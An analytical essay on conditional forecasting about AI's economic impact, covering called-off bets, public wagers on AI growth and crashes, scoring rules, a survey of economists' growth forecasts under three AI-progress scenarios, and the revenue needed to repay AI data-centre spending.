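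The size of a violation is more informative than whether one occurred. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' conditional estimates that statements are true, false or neither satisfy four inequalities exactly. The highest pass rate for any combination of model and subject was 0.206%, but even a tiny violation counted as a failure. Those statements were not forecasts, and neither Potash's puzzles nor next-day share prices are much like a question about AI investment in 2029. The evidence that the best models are nearly coherent therefore comes from easier problems than the ones in this dispute.

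### Betting on Y while disagreeing about X

Petra gives Alphabet and Amazon a 10% chance of raising spending by 25%, but she thinks their cloud income would have a 60% chance of doubling if they did. Omar gives the spending increase an 80% chance and thinks income would then have only a 30% chance of doubling. They can make a called-off bet, which is cancelled if spending doesn't rise by 25%, using a ticket that pays $1 if income doubles. Any price between 30 and 60 cents works for both. At 45 cents, Petra buys the ticket from Omar, and each expects to gain 15 cents if the bet stands.

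Petra has less reason to bother, though, because she expects a refund nine times out of ten. Her expected profit today is 1.5 cents, while Omar's is 12 cents.

The most famous bet over rival theories in economics was a called-off bet, meaning it would be void unless a stated condition held. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make natural resources scarcer and more expensive, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), they put $200 on each of five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and compared inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. The loser would pay the change in the value of the basket. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent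 Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* describes a war clause that would have voided the bet if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods. The 1980s were among his 15 worst, and 1998–2008 was his best. Simon's win therefore didn't prove that he was right about scarcity, though many people took it as proof. The results don't show that Ehrlich's theory was better either, because the periods overlap and amount to only about 11 separate decades.

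The winner also depends on how one adjusts for inflation. The HumanProgress analysis measured the metals' prices in hours of a manual worker's labour, and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of the periods from 1900 to 2019. With wartime periods excluded, he would have won 69.9%. The excluded periods include the War on Terror, which removes years of the commodity boom that favoured Ehrlich.

Both men's theories were about the long run, while metal prices over ten years also depend on recessions and political events. Suppose Ehrlich's theory implied a 70% chance of higher prices after a decade and Simon's implied 40%. A fall would then be twice as likely under Simon's theory (60%) as under Ehrlich's (30%), so seeing one would only double the odds in Simon's favour. Our World in Data finds better evidence for Simon in the long-term record. Prices in recent years were similar to those of 1900,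 although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

Simon won his earlier bet with Ehrlich, but that did not settle which outcomes were a fair test. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a different bet in 1995, which Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude in *Care to Wager Again?* that the measurable indicators favoured Ehrlich and Schneider over the first decade.

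### Public bets on AI

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the largest stakes of the AI bets described here. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The bet is still open and could run until early 2034.

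At odds of 4 to 1, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the probability of explosive growth is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below. We can't tell from the bet how far from 20% either of their estimates is. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. But the bet has no condition about AI, so if growth stays ordinary, Moll will win whether AI stalled or became extremely capable without transforming the economy. A companion bet, void unless AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company by 2030, would test the second possibility.

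A smaller bet concerns a crash. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. At least two of three things must happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The November 2026 fall in AI shares doesn't count toward the bet, because all three criteria concern revenue. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue largely held up. In that case, only the Nvidia criterion would probably be met, and he would lose the bet despite being right about the crash. In their published estimates, Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gave him about 4%.

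The AI critic Gary Marcus has an open bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel will judge the outcome. These odds favour Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding, while Marcus only needs to think the chance is below 91%.

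Another offer shows how a dispute about timing can prevent a bet. In February 2026, Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a wager that the US economy would remain "normal" until February 2029. DeBoer chose economic measures because he thought people could later redefine terms such as AGI, according to a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*. Alexander expected AGI in the early 2030s and large economic effects a few years after that. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports that he was willing to make the same bet for 2036.

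DeBoer's offer also required all 17 of his conditions to hold. One was that no official occupational category would lose half its jobs, but *zeshen's Shortform* notes that some categories are small enough to do so fairly easily. On the Manifold market *Will the US economy still be normal*, prices for five of the conditions ranged from 71% to 86%, so the implied chance that all 17 hold is at most 71%. Multiplying the five prices gives 34%, but that assumes the conditions are independent, and an economic upheaval would probably break several at once.

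### Scoring a forecast whose condition may fail

A conditional question on Metaculus has a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent happens and another if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example in which Alphabet's market value had a 56% chance of falling if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing doesn't reach 5%, Metaculus annuls the first forecast and scores the second as an ordinary question. The child can also be numerical, such as a date or an amount, but the parent must have a yes-or-no answer.

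When forecasters predict both branches of a conditional, one of the forecasts will eventually be scored, but that can take decades. Metaculus hosts four such pairs, based on the conditional-trees study by McCaslin and colleagues. In all four, the child question is whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Even if the parent question resolves by 2030, forecasters may have to wait another 70 years for a score.

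The score should come from a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. If she believes Y has a 70% chance, she expects a score of −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.79 if she reports 40%. Hanson adapted this rule to prediction markets, and *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) builds on his design.

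If a forecaster is scored only when the condition X occurs, she still does best by reporting what she believes, provided that her forecast doesn't influence X. If X doesn't occur, she gets no score, whatever she said. The organiser should leave these void questions out of her average, because entering each one as zero would count as a perfect score.

The logarithmic rule also separates skill at forecasting the condition from skill at forecasting what follows:

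log P(X and Y) = log P(X) + log P(Y|X)

Suppose Alphabet and Amazon do raise their spending by 25% and their cloud income doubles. Petra and Omar would then score as follows.

| | Petra | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises: log P(X) | log 0.10 = −2.30 | log 0.80 = −0.22 |
| Income doubles, given the spending: log P(Y\|X) | log 0.60 = −0.51 | log 0.30 = −1.20 |
| Both happen: log P(X and Y) | log 0.06 = −2.81 | log 0.24 = −1.43 |

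Omar has the better total because he was right to expect the spending. The total alone doesn't show that Petra did better on the question they had bet on, which was whether higher income would follow. If the companies don't raise their spending, Petra scores −0.11 and Omar −1.61 for the spending forecast, and their conditional forecasts go untested.

### How many questions it takes

One result can't show that Petra is the better conditional forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% on a series of similar questions and is right about the frequency, while a rival gives 40%. Each time Y happens, the odds that the first forecaster is right rise by a factor of 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. Each time it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.30/0.60, or one half. To reach odds of 20 to 1 from an even start, the expected number of settled questions is roughly

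log 20 / [0.7 × log(0.70/0.40) + 0.3 × log(0.30/0.60)] = 3.00 / 0.184 ≈ 16

If X occurs a quarter of the time, it takes about 65 questions to get 16 that can be scored. The number is much larger if the conditions are rarer or the forecasts are closer together.

| Rival forecasts, when 70% is right | Settled questions | Asked if X occurs 25% of the time | Asked if X occurs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
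| 70% against 40% | 16 | 65 | 330 |
| 70% against 60% | 140 | 550 | 2,800 |

These figures are for a forecaster with average luck. With 16 settled questions, the better forecaster has only a 45% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1. For a 90% chance, she would need about 42 settled questions, which means asking roughly 170. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament of conditional questions, lists 50 questions over 14 months. If a quarter of their conditions were met, only 12 or 13 forecasts about what happens when the condition holds would count.

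The arithmetic also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Twenty forecasts about what Alphabet, Amazon and their suppliers will do if AI shares crash all depend on the same crash. All twenty are void if it doesn't happen, and if it does, one surprise about its cause could make most of them wrong at once. Sixteen settled questions are enough only if they come from sixteen largely separate events, and there may not be that many in AI investment before the dispute has shifted to other questions.

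## A worked case: economists' forecasts under three speeds of AI progress

Researchers can compare conditional forecasts years before anyone can score them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and 13 co-authors, compares such forecasts for the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave a probability for each of three speeds of AI progress and predicted growth, employment and inequality under each. They also made unconditional forecasts. The answers help show whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how the improvement would affect the economy.

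The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Of the economists, 43 came from a group that works on growth and technology, 24 from one that works on AI, and 2 from one made up of especially well-known economists. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. Reweighting cannot correct for other differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among people willing to spend about eight hours on the questions.

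### Three scenarios and an imagined panel

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
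- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios do not assume that anyone uses the capability, since regulation or the difficulty of changing a business could delay adoption.

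The real world may not match any of these scenarios, because software could advance much faster than robotics. So participants forecast which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. Every possible future then falls under exactly one scenario, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. But participants also had to guess how the panel would choose, including how it would weigh very capable software against much less capable robots.

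On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They disagreed most about the slow scenario, where the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 60%. For the rapid scenario, the middle half ran from 7% to 20%.

### Growth and employment under each scenario

The table shows the median forecasts. Growth is the average annual change in real GDP over five years, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The weighted average uses the group's average probability for each scenario as that scenario's weight.

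| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists: growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Economists: participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Economists: participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| AI experts: growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
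| AI experts: growth, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

For the economists' growth forecasts to 2030, the calculation is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

which is very close to their unconditional 2.5%. The AI experts' figures fit less well, especially for 2045–2049. Because these are group medians and means, that doesn't show that individual experts contradicted themselves, and the economists' good fit doesn't prove that each of them was consistent. Karger and colleagues ran coherence checks on individual answers and let participants revise those that failed.

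The economists forecast faster growth than most official and private forecasters, eight of whom expected between 1.9% and 2.1% for 2025–2029. Their forecast of 2.5% was still only slightly above the recent average of 2.4%, even though they thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips to slow the spread of AI, or an ageing population and trade wars to offset its benefits.

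One percentage point of growth adds up over time, so with rapid progress the US economy in 2050 would be worth $54.7 trillion, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by the unconditional forecast. But the economists were very unsure about growth in that scenario, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.0% and 7.0% for 2045–2049. Among the AI experts, at least a quarter gave a best guess of 10% or more for the same years. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some writers on AI consider possible.

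Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts' median for rapid progress is slightly lower, at 54.0%. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the jobs lost in the rapid scenario to AI. They multiplied the 4.2-point gap between the economists' forecasts for slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%) by an adult population of about 270 million, which gives about 11 million, and rounded down. This treats the whole gap as an effect of AI, which they caution is a simplification.

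The dates also make the growth figures for 2025–2029 hard to interpret. The imagined panel judges AI at the end of 2030, a year after this period ends. If AI reached the rapid scenario only in 2030, it would meet the condition too late to raise growth in 2025–2029. A small difference in growth between scenarios is therefore weak evidence about how the economy would respond after several years of using such systems.

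### Where the variance comes from

Karger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI progress. They measured variation using variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

They first fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth. They did this once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. Participants had not given 10th and 90th percentiles for the other two scenarios, so the researchers combined slow and moderate progress and inferred that distribution from the rest. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.3% with it and 2.5% overall must expect, without it,

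(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 = 2.37%

The same approach gives the variance without rapid progress.

Next, they pooled the distributions. This works like a lottery that draws a scenario according to the average probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's distribution for that scenario. Economists who think a scenario likely have a greater chance of selection when it comes up. For growth to 2030, the pooled results had a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points. Squaring this gives a variance of 2.23, which the researchers split into four parts:

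| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth even if the scenario is known | 78.7% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Economists give the rapid scenario different probabilities | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. The remaining 16.4% comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about growth within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI rather than how fast it will improve.

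The last two rows of the table together account for 5.2% of the variance, and most of that is each economist's own uncertainty. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance is unsure whether it will happen but doesn't necessarily disagree with anyone. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a thread that attributes the whole 5.2% to disagreement about AI capabilities, which is an easy mistake to make.

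This calculation failed for some economists because their own answers were inconsistent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and thinks that, if it happens, growth is as likely to be above 6% as below it. She must then give growth at least a 20% chance of exceeding 6% overall. If she also gives growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 4%, no distribution for the other scenarios can reconcile her answers. The calculation then produces a negative variance for slow and moderate progress.

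Karger and colleagues dropped these distributions as incoherent. They report dropping 11–21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question and date, but their appendix lists about 6–16%, with 7% for growth to 2030. Some of the conflicts may come from fitting bell curves to answers that don't follow one. Dropping the distributions could also bias the results, because people who think rapid progress is likely and would greatly raise growth are especially at risk of failing the test, and the choice of scenario would matter most for them.

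### Cunningham's view that the dispute is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, such as 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs economists in March 2023 and 2.8 points from three academics two months later. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over its current economic impact, how quickly businesses will adopt it, or how well its services can replace those that people provide.

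Some of the widest gaps between published forecasts seem to support him. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include GDP growth of 18% a year. Its first question about this gap is which jobs AI can automate. Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu and more optimistic theorists partly agree on the mechanisms but make very different assumptions about AI.

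However, assuming highly capable AI doesn't remove all the disagreement. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give explosive growth by 2100 only about a 50% chance even if AI can broadly replace human labour. In METR's pilot survey, respondents also differed widely over social effects after they were all asked to assume faster AI progress.

Cunningham compared forecasters who made their own assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions, so both could be right about the people they studied. Published estimates may vary because forecasters imagine different AI systems, and economists may still disagree when they all consider the same systems.

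### What happens if someone expects 20% growth

The 0.3% share for disagreement about AI progress depends heavily on how much difference economists think the progress would make. In this method,

variance from disagreement about progress = variance of the probabilities for rapid progress × (difference in expected growth)²

The published shares imply that expected growth differs by about 1 percentage point between the rapid scenario and the combined slow and moderate one, and that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The product of the squares of these two numbers is 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, which is 0.3% of 2.23. Someone who expects almost the same growth in every scenario will hardly change her growth forecast when she changes her mind about how fast AI will progress.

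Another group's probabilities for rapid progress might vary just as much, but its members might expect, on average, 20% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The difference is then 17.6 points instead of 1, so disagreement about progress contributes 0.08² × 17.6², or about 1.98. If disagreement about growth within each scenario stays at its original 0.36 (16.1% of 2.23), the shares change as follows.

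| Source of variance | Economists surveyed | Group expecting 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 4.5% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 89.6% |
| Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress | 0.3% | 5.0% |

In this hypothetical group, disagreement about AI progress accounts for about 85% of all disagreement, compared with 2% among the economists surveyed, so the group would fit Cunningham's description. Real people who expected such fast growth would probably disagree more about exactly how fast it would be, which would lower the 85%.

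On the same assumptions, the two kinds of disagreement are equal when expected growth under rapid progress is about 10%. Karger and colleagues capped growth at that level in their pooled distributions to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap is reasonable for that purpose, but under it a forecast of 20% would count much like one of 10%, so a group that disagreed mostly about AI would seem to disagree about equally over AI and economics.

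Two more invented forecasters, Lena and Viktor, disagree in the way a typical economist in the survey would disagree with someone who expects 20% growth under rapid progress. Both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid progress. Lena gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects 3.3% growth if it happens, while Viktor gives it a 60% chance and expects 20%. The table shows the unconditional forecast for each combination of their views.

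| | Growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid | Growth of 20% if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% (Lena) | 4.9% |
| 60% chance of rapid progress | 2.9% | 13.0% (Viktor) |

Lena's forecast would rise by 0.4 points if she adopted only Viktor's probability, and by 2.3 points if she adopted only his view of the economic effects. Adopting both would add more than 10 points. Most of the gap between them arises because Viktor thinks rapid progress is both likely and transformative, so it can't be attributed entirely to their disagreement about AI or entirely to their disagreement about economics. Lena would do better to ask Viktor why he expects 20% growth under rapid progress than to ask him for evidence about AI benchmarks, which would barely change her growth forecast even if it convinced her that he was right about the technology.

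A second survey offers some evidence that real economists are like Lena. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its standing panel. The 54 economists who answered gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the median in the main survey. Their unconditional growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5%, the same as in the main survey, and their growth forecast under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. With a difference of only 1 percentage point in growth between the scenarios, ten extra points of probability would raise expected growth by 0.1 points. The panel's economists may have differed from the main sample in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how individuals change their minds.

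### Disagreement that the scenarios hide

The 16.1% for disagreement about growth within a scenario includes disagreement about factors other than AI. For example, two economists may agree that AI will add half a percentage point to growth but disagree about immigration or trade wars. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, in which economists expect close to ordinary growth.

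Part of the paper's conclusion still holds after a rough adjustment. Disagreement about growth under rapid progress accounts for 5.6% of the total variance, even though economists give rapid progress only a 14% chance. If they disagreed no more about growth under rapid progress than at the other speeds, that share would be about 1.7%. The extra 3.9% may reflect disagreement about what highly capable AI would do, and it is much less than 16.1% but still well above 0.3%.

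Karger and colleagues also identify a problem with combining several kinds of progress in each scenario. The rapid scenario includes research, software, creative writing and robotics. One economist might picture brilliant software with mediocre robots, while another pictures robots that can run factories. If they then forecast different growth, the method will count this as disagreement about economics, even though they assumed different technology. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect is small because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

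Progress has already been uneven. In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of the software jobs that take a day. METR's tentative 11-hour time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds that standard, at least on benchmark tasks, but it doesn't measure whether a robot can unload a dishwasher.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Suppose two economists agree that growth would be 3% if AI only just met the scenario's description and 20% if it went far beyond it. One thinks 5% of rapid futures would go that far, and the other thinks half would. Their average forecasts for rapid progress are then 3.85% and 11.5%. They agree about the economics, but the method would count the whole difference as economic disagreement. Karger and colleagues also recognise this problem, and note that their sample and scenarios may not represent the people who expect the fastest progress.

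Combining slow and moderate progress hides disagreement in the same way. The economists' probabilities varied most for the slow scenario, but the variance calculation only separates rapid progress from the other two scenarios. Moving from slow to moderate progress raises their median growth forecast by 0.6 points. If their probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 points, as the range of answers suggests, separating the two scenarios would attribute roughly another 1% of the total variance to disagreement about AI. That is several times the published 0.3%, but still small compared with the disagreement about growth.

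The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Progress could be slow until then and speed up afterwards, so two people who both assume the slow scenario may expect very different technology in 2050. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts. Some of that disagreement must be about jobs and retirement, but the published figures don't show how much is instead about what AI will be able to do between 2030 and 2050. A follow-up survey could ask participants to assume a particular level of AI in 2040, with separate levels for cognitive work and robotics, before asking about jobs in 2050.

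## Conditional claims about whether AI investment pays off

Even if the economy grows fast, AI companies may not recover what they spend on data centres and chips, since most of the gains could go to their customers. Investors ask a narrower conditional question: if a company spends a certain amount on equipment, how much revenue must the equipment bring in to be worth buying?

### What a year of spending has to earn

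Four numbers determine the answer. C is the amount spent, L is how many years the equipment lasts, r is the yearly return that investors require, and m is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If the equipment brings in the same revenue every year, then

required yearly revenue = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / m

Before the division by m, the formula is the standard one for repaying a loan in equal yearly instalments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company guidance and finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Suppose they spend $725 billion, the equipment lasts five years and investors require a 10% annual return. The yearly instalment is then about $191 billion. With a cash margin of 50%, only half of each dollar of revenue is available to pay it, so the companies need about $383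 billion of revenue a year for five years.

The requirement rises to $583 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $333 billion if it lasts six. Chip life therefore seems decisive, and estimates of it vary. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) says a chip may cover its costs for only two to five years, because new ones quickly outperform it.

But if the companies keep spending $725 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they will eventually have five years' purchases in use at once, and each year's purchases will have to earn their own $383 billion.

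| Life of equipment | Revenue needed per year's spending | Total revenue needed each year | Yearly revenue per dollar of equipment in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $583 billion | $1.75 trillion | $0.80 |
| 5 years | $383 billion | $1.91 trillion | $0.53 |
| 6 years | $333 billion | $2.00 trillion | $0.46 |

Within this range, the total hardly depends on how long the equipment lasts. If investors required no return, the total would be $1.45 trillion in every row, because the companies would only have to replace what wears out. The required return adds more when equipment lasts longer, because investors then have more money tied up in it. A short life still hurts the companies, because they must collect nearly the same revenue from half as much equipment.

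The margin and the level of future spending matter far more. The next table gives the total revenue needed each year, assuming a five-year life and a 10% return.

| Yearly spending | 70% margin | 50% margin | 33% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
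| $1.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $5.9 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

All of these totals assume that the spending continues. If the four companies stopped buying equipment after 2026, that year's purchases would still need only $383 billion a year. But the companies' plans suggest that they will keep buying. According to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), the bank's strategists expect spending by the five largest spenders, which include Oracle, to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to over $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. The German article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, forecast about $1.3 trillion for 2027, though Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in high expectations.

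Treating all of this capex as AI spending is a simplification. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* points out that the totals for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, include other investments. It cites the research firm IDC's estimate of $497 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026. Using that figure would lower the requirement for one year's spending from $383 billion to $262 billion. The research firm Gartner counts a wider range of equipment and estimates more than $1 trillion.

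The formula also assumes that everything the companies buy lasts equally long. If 30% of the $725 billion went on buildings that last 20 years and the rest on equipment that lasts five, the companies would need $319 billion a year instead of $383 billion. Delays would raise the requirement. If chips become obsolete five years after purchase but spend the first year in storage because their data centre isn't ready, the companies have four years to earn back the cost plus a year's return, and they need $503 billion a year. Such delays are a real possibility, since the Business Times cites a count of roughly $200 billion in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026.

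### Why estimates run from $2 trillion to $10 trillion

In The National Memo's *Expert Warns That AI Bust Is Now Inevitable* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator says AI needs $2 trillion in annual revenue to recoup the investment, which he puts at about $700 billion for 2026. This is one of the lower published figures. He attributes the $2 trillion to research and doesn't state a margin or an equipment life. The formula gives $1.85 trillion for constant spending of $700 billion a year with a five-year life, a 10% return and a 50% margin, so his figure is at least consistent with ordinary assumptions.

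Marin Ivezic, founder of Applied Quantum, puts the annual revenue providers need at $2.5 trillion. TechRadar's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* describes his "50-Cent Rule", under which providers must earn about 50 cents of revenue a year for every dollar they invest, close to the 53 cents in the table for five-year equipment. Ivezic counts $1.5 trillion of hardware spending since 2022 and another $1 trillion each year from now on. For the $1.5 trillion plus one year of new spending, the rule requires only $1.25 trillion in annual revenue. It would require $2.5 trillion only once total investment reached $5 trillion, three and a half years from now at $1 trillion a year.

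TechRadar also reports that AI would have to do the work of 250 million full-time employees, at $100,000 each, to earn the $2.5 trillion. Those employees would cost $25 trillion, so the figures are consistent only if AI companies receive a tenth of the value of the labour they replace and their customers keep the rest. If AI companies could charge half of what an employee costs, they would need to replace 50 million. The number of jobs AI would have to replace therefore depends mostly on how much AI companies can charge, and competition tends to reduce that.

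Joachim Klement, an investment strategist, argues that a 10% return would require an additional $2–5 trillion of revenue a year. A reader commenting on klementoninvesting's *What if the AI boom goes into reverse?* (2026) quotes this range and asks whether it implies an investment of $20–50 trillion, since 10% of that is $2–5 trillion. It would if the equipment lasted forever and cost nothing to run. If the equipment lasts five years and the margin is 50%, $2–5 trillion of annual revenue would give a 10% return on an investment of about $3.8–9.5 trillion. That is much less than $20–50 trillion, but it would still take several years of spending at more than today's rate.

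The consultancy Bain uses a different method. It expects the world to spend $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031 and assumes that capital spending will be a quarter of revenue, which implies annual revenue of $6 trillion, according to The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026). TechRadar's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* reports that Bain calls the assumption bold but fair because it matches cloud providers' past spending.

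A past ratio shows what companies have chosen to spend, which may differ from what they must earn. In the formula, a ratio of a quarter corresponds to a cash margin of about 33%. At the formula's 50% margin, $1.5 trillion of yearly spending would require only $4 trillion in revenue, a third less than Bain's requirement. The revenue needed therefore depends on whether the AI business has a margin closer to 50% or 33%.

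Bain expects existing types of consumer and business services to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion by 2031. Subtracting the higher figure from the $6 trillion requirement leaves the $4.2 trillion gap that news reports quote, and subtracting the lower one would leave $4.8 trillion. ITPro lists what Bain thinks could fill the gap: $100–200 billion from search and advertising, $400 billion from autonomous vehicles and logistics, $900 billion from robots and simulations, and $2.7 trillion from new products such as drugs and materials. The largest item has the least evidence behind it. If that revenue failed to appear, companies would probably cut their spending well before 2031, which would lower the requirement.

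The highest estimate comes from Peter Berezin, chief global macro strategist at BCA Research, who thinks the industry could need about $10 trillion a year. Asianet Newsable reports that the total is "based on his assumptions" but gives only one of them, that the five largest hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion in 2027. The formula gives $10 trillion with yearly spending of $1.5 trillion and a 20% margin, or with $2.5 trillion and a 33% margin. The article doesn't include enough detail to tell whether Berezin is more pessimistic than Bain about profits or expects more spending.

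Goldman Sachs's estimate looks much smaller. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reports in *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？* that six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) would need total revenue of $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030, or about $473 billion a year, to earn a 15% return on their spending in 2026 and 2027. Goldman assumes that each gigawatt of computing capacity costs $42 billion to build and earns $11.6 billion a year.

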